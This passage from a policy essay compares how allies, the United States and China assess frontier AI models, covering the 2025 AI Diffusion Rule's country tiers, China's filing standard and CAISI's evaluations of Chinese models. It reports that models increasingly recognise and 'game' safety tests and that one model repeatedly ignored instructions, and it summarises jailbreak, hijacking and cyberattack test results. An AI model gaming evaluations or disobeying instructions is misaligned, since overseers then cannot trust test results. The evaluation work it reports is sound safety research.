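Allies don't formally recognize each other's assessments mainly because most of them don't legally require approval of a frontier model before its release, so they have no approval of their own that a foreign one could replace. Faveri and colleagues found in 2025 that the United States had no federal law specific to systems such as large language models, and that Canada's proposed AI law had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for developers to submit models for testing 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary. The EU and South Korea have binding AI laws, while Japan's is mainly meant to promote the technology.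 Unlike the FDA, CAISI has no mandatory checks that it could waive, so developers' legal duties in the United States wouldn't change even if it decided to trust British tests completely.

Similar laws would not be enough, because test methods are still immature. In June 2026, a foreign government trying to judge Fable's safeguards would have found that UK AISI was close to a universal jailbreak and that the US government was alarmed by a narrower one. By the end of the month, according to Anthropic, CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". These judgements don't strictly contradict one another, since a strong safeguard can still fail against a skilled attacker. But a regulator could not easily have based a decision on them because, as Anthropic points out, the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Some countries also have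 little testing capacity. The World Internet Conference found stable arrangements for red-teaming and system-level evaluation in fewer than 40 per cent of the 24 countries it examined.

When assessment methods are immature, narrow recognition makes more sense than none, as the limits in the Common Criteria arrangement suggest. Allies could start with something like the jailbreak tests of 2024, in which two institutes used different attacks and reached the same conclusion.

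Distrust between the testers explains much less. The American and British institutes published their findings together, and nothing in the joint reports suggests that either thought the other incompetent or dishonest. The difficulty in 2026 was that the US government, and later American companies, would not always give allies access to the models. That is a problem of trust, but accepting British test results would not settle whether Britain can have access to a dangerous model.

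Losing access to models before release may push allies to rely on American assessments anyway. If Britain cannot test a model itself by then, it has to depend on what CAISI or the developer chooses to share, or go without an assessment. Unlike the FDA in its dealings with European inspectorates, Britain has no right to audit or repeat CAISI's tests, or to see all the results.

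## How did the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule rank countries by trust?

In January 2025, seventeen months before the US government cut foreign users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export regulation called the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule put every country into one of three groups, each with different access to American chips and models, and listed the places that could get advanced AI chips in almost any quantity. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, two days before exporters had to start complying, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. But it set out in unusual detail which governments Washington trusted with the means of building frontier AI, and why.

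### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. The broadest exception covered 18 destinations: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers there could order any number of chips without a licence if they signed a certificate about how they would use them. The buyer's headquarters, including any parent company's, also had to be in one of these destinations, so a data centre in Germany did not qualify if its parent company was based in Poland or China.

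The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau took this group from an existing list that had nothing to do with AI. The rule kept the existing strict controls on these countries, under which the bureau would normally refuse a licence. The law firm Gibson Dunn's client note *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) also lists Cyprus in this group, although Cyprus belongs to the EU.

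All other countries were in the middle group, including India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. Ten of the EU's 27 members were among the favoured 18, but others, such as Poland, Portugal and Greece, were in the middle group. Companies in these middle-group countries could still buy chips, but large orders needed a licence and counted towards a national cap.

### Alliance, export controls or AI safety?

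The rule gives two reasons for the favoured list. The governments on it had taken measures against diversion, the transfer of technology to users Washington wants to keep it from. These places also had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. The second reason is loosely defined. When the rule justifies the same list again in its part on AI models, it describes the ecosystem as one that encourages activities with economic benefits.

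Alliance with the United States doesn't fully explain the list. Ireland and Taiwan were both on it, though Ireland is neutral and Taiwan has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the middle group instead.

Export-control practice explains more of the ranking. Gibson Dunn argues that the common factor in the middle group was Washington's belief that these governments had not yet adopted controls on AI chips like its own. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) similarly describes the 18 as countries that had openly sided with Washington on China, particularly over export controls. This explanation fits the first of the rule's two official reasons, but the rule names the countries right after those reasons, without findings about any of them. Germany and Poland apply the same EU regulation on exports with military uses,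 although each issues its own licences and enforces the regulation itself. Polish officials could not have learned from this passage what Germany had done that Poland had not. The FDA, by contrast, had assessed each European drug inspectorate separately.

Neither reason concerns how a government regulates or tests AI. The EU's AI Act binds both Germany and Poland, but only Germany was on the favoured list. Singapore and Kenya were in the middle group even though they belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, while Taiwan made the favoured list without being a member. The rule ranked countries by how far the US trusted them to keep chips out of Chinese hands and use them in ways that suited American interests, not by their skill at evaluating dangerous models.

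Even that trust was limited. The rule says that exports carry some risk even to "a U.S. ally with a robust export control system".

### What the cap allowed

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training frontier models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Each middle-group country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

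$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 49{,}900 \text{ H100s}$$

Converting the rule's other limits in the same way gives results that match the rounded figures in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer in a year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
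| One country whose government gave assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap, and would refuse them after that. Chips exported before 2025 didn't count towards the cap, and chips that broke or left the country came off the total. Because the cap was measured in total processing performance (TPP), a chip twice as fast as the H100 would have used up twice as much of it.

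If a country put all 50,000 H100s allowed under the cap in one cluster and used them at 40 per cent of their top speed, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 58 days. The rule treated models trained with more operations than that as sensitive, so the cap alone would not have kept a country from training one. The bureau meant the cap to keep the country behind developers with much larger clusters.

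Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. The White House said the great majority of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. All the subsidiaries of one parent company counted as a single buyer, so a firm could not split its order among them. But 30 unrelated buyers, each taking the maximum, could together have imported 51,000 chips in a year, more than the country's whole allocation for three years. Chips with so many owners would have been hard to combine for one training run, and exporters had to report the larger shipments to the bureau.

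A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100 per cent if it assured Washington that it would protect the chips. According to the White House, these arrangements would align the country's policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States. The assurances did not put a country on the favoured list. When the bureau published the rule, the list of countries with a higher cap was still empty.

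### Approved companies

The rule let some data-centre operators have far more chips than a country's cap allowed, if they accepted strict conditions. It called these operators "validated end users" and divided them into two kinds.

A "universal" validated end user had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 favoured destinations. One approval let it build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group, but it could keep no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power in middle-group countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. For example, an American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them.

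A "national" validated end user could be based anywhere except the embargoed group, but it needed a separate approval for each country. Its limit rose every quarter until 2027, and the bureau set it about 12 months behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The bureau wrote in one passage that operators from the middle group could get this status only if their government had an arrangement with Washington, but in another it wrote only that Washington might seek assurances.

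Approved operators' chips did not count towards the country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). For large data centres, the company's status would therefore have mattered more than the country's. The American company in the example could have installed more chips in Poland than the whole national allocation for buyers without approval, and by 2027 one approved Polish operator could have had more than six times that allocation.

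AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulation's several pages of conditions for approval. Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding American security standard for cloud services, and have an independent assessor confirm this every year. They had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains and deny unescorted access to people who had worked for the Chinese government or military. Twice a year they had to report how many chips each site held, and the bureau could review their records on site. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would show that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

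The rule thus combined the premises of mutual recognition and arms control. It granted status by country, as recognition agreements do, and an ordinary buyer in Britain or Japan only had to sign a certificate. For very large orders, the exporter sent the certificate to the bureau. But the rule also checked approved operators through reports, audits and site visits, methods closer to arms control. These checks applied to American companies and those from friendly countries too.

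The Diffusion Rule gave little recognition to other governments' work. The FDA had come to rely on European inspectors, but the rule gave French and Japanese officials no similar role. The annual assessor had to be accredited by the American FedRAMP programme, so approval from an allied government's cybersecurity agency would not have been enough.

The Diffusion Rule offered China neither recognition nor verification. It excluded companies based in embargoed countries, so a Chinese operator could not have earned approval by opening its data centres to American inspectors. In the audit dispute, access to American stock exchanges had given China a reason to let inspectors in. The rule used access to chips as a similar incentive for friendly countries, but offered China nothing in return for openness.

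### Control of model weights

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that training produces, because someone who steals them can run a frontier model without training it or getting the developer's permission. Exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse for users outside the favoured group. Companies based in the United States or a favoured destination could still store such weights in middle-group countries if their facilities were secure enough. The control also covered models that foreign companies had trained on chips subject to American export law.

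The rule exempted open-weight models, because the bureau judged that for now their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, since nobody would need to steal them. The US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department would help identify these closed models by comparing capabilities, so a good safety assessment would not have exempted a model. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further and barred that use.

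### Objections and replies

On the day the rule came out, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected to its restrictions on some member states, saying the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also protested. The rule treated countries within the EU's single market differently. A Dutch company could have bought 200,000 chips without a licence, but only if it promised not to pass them on to a Polish company or rent that company enough computing power to train a model above the threshold.

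Other critics thought the rule would drive countries away from the United States. The Diplomat described it as a "two-tiered world order" that was unlikely to work and might backfire. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that customers in the middle group would doubt they could rely on American supply and might turn to China. That was more a long-term danger, because Chinese chipmakers could not yet meet demand at home.

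American businesses also objected to how the government had made the rule. The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC) supported the rule's security aims but complained that the government had bypassed the normal procedure and not consulted industry properly. Nvidia said officials had drafted the rule in secret. The White House replied that it had spent ten months talking to companies, members of Congress and foreign partners. Both accounts may be right, since officials can hold many meetings without showing anyone a draft.

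Defenders of the rule mostly argued that China was already obtaining chips through other countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) adds that data centres tend to be built where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and that some of these places may not be reliably aligned with the United States and may be hard to insulate from Chinese influence. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared exporting advanced AI to sending missile blueprints to countries that collaborate with China. Anthropic argued in a submission that the framework would help the United States extend its lead, though as an American developer it also stood to benefit from limits on foreign competitors.

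These arguments justify closer control of countries where smuggling is a serious problem, but they are much weaker as reasons for giving Portugal a cap and Spain none. The list would have been easier to defend if it had come with published criteria and a way for countries to show that they met them.

### What replaced the tiers

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged American diplomacy, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, promised to share American AI with trusted foreign countries and keep it from adversaries. The administration still sorted countries by trust, but it no longer published a list of the favoured ones. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases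 Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) reports that the administration's new guidance made exporters do more of the checking.

Individual deals replaced national caps. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Each chip has more than twice the H100's TPP, so one company's full allotment would have exceeded the old cap for its whole country.

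The administration also built coalitions. *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (Sokler, Hecht et al., 2025) describes a strategy of bringing allies together around export controls, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to secure chip and AI supply chains. Its first members included Israel and Singapore, both from the Diffusion Rule's middle group. The American AI Exports Program, which invited companies to propose packages of American AI technology for foreign buyers, emphasized trusted suppliers. Its call for proposals (Federal Register, 2026) ran from April to June 2026.

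In January 2026 the bureau also relaxed its policy towards China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a limit on sales to China relative to American sales. A year earlier, the bureau had planned to ration chips of this power to Poland. The policy changed because the US government had changed its mind about whether selling such chips to China served American interests, not because China had become more trustworthy than Poland.

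Chinese companies could also avoid the export controls by renting chips in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling them such access. The Diffusion Rule had tried to prevent this by setting conditions for data-centre operators, and in November 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule that addressed remote access directly. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule.

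The interim final rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. It adds requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion.

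A ranking by trust therefore survives in a different form. The Diffusion Rule treated every country as a risk unless it was on the favoured list, whereas the current rules impose national licence requirements only on the countries they name. Poland is no longer in a lower group than Germany. China is still near the bottom, though it can apply for some chips that the bureau would once have refused by default. For countries in between, access depends partly on deals that Washington negotiates case by case, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of it reflects trust and how much commercial interest.

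How much the United States trusts a country also depends on what it is trusting that country to do. Singapore helped American officials test AI models and joined Pax Silica, yet exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there because of the risk that the chips will end up serving China. Exporters that report the sale can supply American companies' data centres in Singapore without a licence, but this exception doesn't cover data centres owned by Singaporean companies.

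## Do Chinese and American AI safety assessments test for the same things?

Chinese and American safety assessments mostly test for different things. China requires an assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, largely covering what the chatbot says about politics, discrimination and people's rights. American government testing is voluntary and mainly measures what a model can do, especially in hacking. Both governments have also named a few severe dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons, but the Chinese institutes that test for those dangers have no power to stop a release.

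### How China clears a public AI service

The legal basis for China's safety assessments is the interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company keeps for research or internal use. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's safety and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this filing system as the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services.

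The provider tests the service itself or hires an outside evaluator. It then sends the provincial cyberspace office a report, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and an account of its training data. Provincial officials review these documents and try out the service before passing the application to Beijing, where CAC makes the final decision and issues a filing number. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model only has to register, which is quicker. CAC had listed 346 filed services by the end of March 2025. Its lists name the services and their providers but give no test results.

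The assessment follows a standard that began as technical guidance in February 2024 and became a national standard, GB/T 45654, in November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) contains the full text. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but it is hard to avoid in practice because it gives detail that the binding measures lack. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* makes this point about an earlier draft. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to write the standard.

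The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting separatism or terrorism, and spreading pornography or false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter mainly for services in fields such as medicine and critical infrastructure.

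Providers build three banks of questions, which they must update at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for a test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
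| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The third bank must include questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by refusing all questions about China. The testers look at the model's output before any filter alters it.

These pass marks apply to scores averaged over many risks, so passing is weak evidence of safety on any one risk. Suppose a provider builds question banks of the minimum size with the minimum number of terrorism questions, 50 in the first bank and 20 in the second. A random sample would then contain about 25 terrorism questions out of 1,000 for the first test and 12 out of 300 for the second. A model that answered all of these unacceptably and every other question acceptably would score about 97.5 per cent and 96 per cent, and would pass both tests.

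Terrorism is also the closest the list comes to weapons. It has no entry for designing a pathogen, attacking a computer network or escaping human control. The standard requires providers to look for hidden backdoors in their models, audit their code for vulnerabilities and repeat the assessment after important updates. But they don't have to find out whether their models could help a capable person do something catastrophic.

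### China's newer work on severe risks

Chinese officials have addressed severe risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and the national computer emergency centre issued it in September 2024 and published version 2.0 a year later, under CAC's guidance. Asia Society reports that version 2.0 covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that it introduces a system for grading risks. Asia Society calls the framework the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. Developers can use a classification to identify risks, but a regulator would still need to specify tests and pass marks before it could certify anything.

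The most detailed Chinese tests for severe risks come from research organisations. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "red lines" for capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without much stronger protection, and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A companion report tested Chinese and American models for skills such as hacking, biology and chemistry, manipulation, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but the testers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

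GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a Geneva security-policy centre, says that this framework "requires" testing before release. The requirement applies only to developers who choose to adopt the framework, because neither the laboratory nor Concordia is a regulator. Since November 2025, Concordia has also run a monitoring project that compares models from Chinese and foreign companies on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, but a poor result has no legal consequence.

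The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, is closer to the government. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three and medium for nine, which leaves two above medium. But CAICT has anonymised most of its results, so a foreign regulator could not use them to make decisions about a particular model.

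In November 2026, a World Internet Conference report went further than the filing standard. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way for people to take over or shut the system down. Its contributors included many Chinese companies and state-linked institutes, but the report excludes military uses and states that it represents no country's position.

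Companies seldom show that they do this kind of testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to just 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The low figure is stronger evidence of limited disclosure than of carelessness, because the companies may have run other tests privately and the count includes years when most models were too weak to pose much danger.

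In August 2026, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company used the time to test and strengthen its controls. In October, the private American evaluator Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. In other tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

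### What American authorities test and require

The US has no equivalent of the Chinese filing system. Its main evaluator, CAISI, tests American models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can advise a company against releasing a model but cannot prohibit its release. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has also assessed, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

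President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a national security process. According to Asia Society, security agencies and CAISI will develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and a model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The benchmark is secret because a public threshold could reveal what American cyber operators consider dangerous. The order explicitly rejects compulsory licensing. It deals mainly with finding software vulnerabilities, writing exploits and attacking critical infrastructure, and largely leaves out biological weapons and loss of control.

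State law covers more dangers but leaves the testing to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers must also summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents such as the theft of model weights. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law sets a pass mark like China's 90 per cent, so two developers can both comply after running quite different tests.

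### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese models without their developers' help, because the weights were public. Its first report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The safeguards differed far more. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST. *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) reports that the same DeepSeek model was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow hidden instructions meant to hijack it during a task.

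The report also included a political test. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and checked the answers against a list of Chinese government narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. Its headline finding was that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many of these narratives as American models did, though the underlying rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed them in 5 per cent of its answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

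That December, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. The evaluation used more questions and narratives than the DeepSeek one, so the scores aren't comparable. Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

The next evaluation shows that results can depend heavily on who picks the tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) put the gap at eight months, using nine benchmarks in five fields, some of which were not public. It had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark and did not suggest that DeepSeek had invented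 its numbers. The disagreement was therefore mostly about which tests to count.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school examinations. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI used data on which models solved which tasks to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. It then rescaled the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The scores measure general ability across the chosen fields and do not show whether either model is safe.

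CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, is the closest of these reports to a full safety assessment. On a benchmark of how far a model gets in turning a browser flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, a marked improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. But the test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it measured willingness to help but not how useful that help would be.

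CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, UK AISI, and published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and just before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators called their findings preliminary because the network had no active defenders and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests.

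### What critics say about the American tests

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author once led AI diplomacy at the State Department, calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the Commerce Department's leaders did not publish the results for months. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports the following month, so any pause was short or did not cover Chinese models.

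In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. That is possible, but it would be true of American models too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a laboratory's finding that within months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. The fixed bank of questions that the Chinese standard prescribes may be especially easy to recognise.

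CAISI's choice of measures also gives Chinese officials reason to doubt that its purpose is only safety. The DeepSeek report found that an American model did similar work for 35 per cent less, and the Kimi K2 report compared download numbers. These comparisons may be useful to American buyers and policymakers, but they don't belong in a safety certificate. Asia Society writes that CAISI's ties to "sometimes politicized" assessments of Chinese companies make it an awkward diplomatic counterpart, even though any serious talks would need its expertise.

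Just Security wants an American standard for trustworthy models to cover political alignment with a foreign adversary. It argues that CAISI has found that this alignment increases with every new Chinese model, in both English and Chinese, but the published scores don't support that. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored in Chinese as an earlier DeepSeek model and less so in English, and its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no political scores.

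CAISI compared the models' safeguards under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its online service, but tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. CAISI acknowledges that testing through Z.ai's service might have given different results. Its method reflects what someone who downloads the model gets, since the download includes no filter, but it does not show how safe Z.ai's own service is, and the service is what China's filing process covers.

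### Four hazards compared

| Hazard and country | Who tests | How | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political content**, China | Providers, then CAC | Question banks with fixed pass marks | Names of filed services, no scores |
| **Political content**, US | CAISI, on some Chinese models | Sensitive questions, with answers compared to a list of Chinese government narratives | Scores in 2025, none in the 2026 reports described above |
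| **Cyberattack**, China | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI, some developers | Voluntary tests of hacking skill | Research reports and a few company results |
| **Cyberattack**, US | CAISI, security agencies, developers | Exploit writing, simulated networks and a classified benchmark | Detailed results for Chinese models; the order's threshold is secret |
| **Biological and chemical weapons**, China | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI | Voluntary tests of knowledge and refusals | Research reports, no official certificate |
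| **Biological and chemical weapons**, US | Developers, CAISI | Knowledge tests, uplift studies and sensitive questions | Developers' summaries; CAISI's results on how readily GLM-5.2 answers biology questions |
| **Loss of control**, China | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI | Voluntary tests for deception and self-replication | Research reports |
| **Loss of control**, US | Developers, private evaluators | Tests for deception, sabotage and disobedience | Developers' and evaluators' reports |

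Political content is the only one of these hazards that has a compulsory test with a fixed pass mark in either country. For the other three, China's public evidence comes mostly from research organisations, and the United States relies heavily on developers.

### Why recognition needs a shared aim

Recognising a foreign rule as equivalent makes sense only if both rules protect against the same thing. A Chinese filing number means that CAC was satisfied with how a service handles the 31 listed risks. Even an American official who trusted CAC completely would learn almost nothing from it about whether the model could help someone spread a virus.

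The two countries' aims are close to opposite on political content. A Chinese assessor would probably mark a model's frank account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 as harming the national image or undermining social stability. CAISI's test would count a denial that there had been a massacre as agreement with a Chinese government narrative. To satisfy both assessments, a developer would have to sell different versions of the model or train it to answer differently in each language.

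The tests also differ in form. China's pass mark allows unacceptable answers to one question in ten, which may be reasonable for insults or inaccuracies. It would be far too lenient for weapons, because someone who wants dangerous instructions can ask again. If a model helped with a given request one time in ten, and each attempt were independent, someone who asked ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting help at least once. In its hijacking and jailbreak tests, by contrast, CAISI tries about 30 known attacks on each model and reports the results for the most effective one.

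The two countries could ignore political content and recognise each other's assessments only for the dangers that worry them both. GCSP lists four that recur in both countries' policies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. A government that censors political speech and one that doesn't will disagree about what counts as mass manipulation, but the other three are plausible common ground. The transatlantic trade agreement of 1998 offers some support for this approach, because it succeeded for telecommunications equipment while its provisions on electrical safety stalled.

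The lack of a shared aim on politics does not rule out mutual recognition of tests for weapons risks, but there is very little to recognise. China has no official test for frontier weapons risks that leads to a certificate, and the American order gives the government access to a model without requiring the government's approval. The most important American cyber threshold is also classified, so China could not see or adopt it, and Washington would be reluctant to show it to a country whose hackers it is trying to stop.

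Agreeing on the name of a danger would not settle how to test for it either. For example, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten technical tasks that involved building an exploit. The model might well have passed a Chinese-style question bank on cyber risk, but it would have failed a practical test. Two honest and competent testers could therefore have accurately reported opposite results.

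Open weights make the problem worse, since a safety assessment that relies on refusals applies only to the model as its developer released it. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. For such models, the two governments would need to agree on how much dangerous capability is too much, even if the model refuses to use it. Neither country has published an official limit of that kind.

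The overlap can still be useful. Chinese experts have asked for exchanges on how to evaluate models, which would be a sensible way to measure it. Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supports sharing evaluation and red-teaming methods but insists that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the US alone defines. Her condition rules out the simplest solution, having Chinese laboratories run CAISI's tests, but would allow tests that the two sides write together.

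### Who in China could certify a frontier model?

No Chinese body is clearly in charge of judging frontier AI risk. Asia Society finds that Beijing, like Washington, has separated the people who know how to test models from the people with the power to act on the results.

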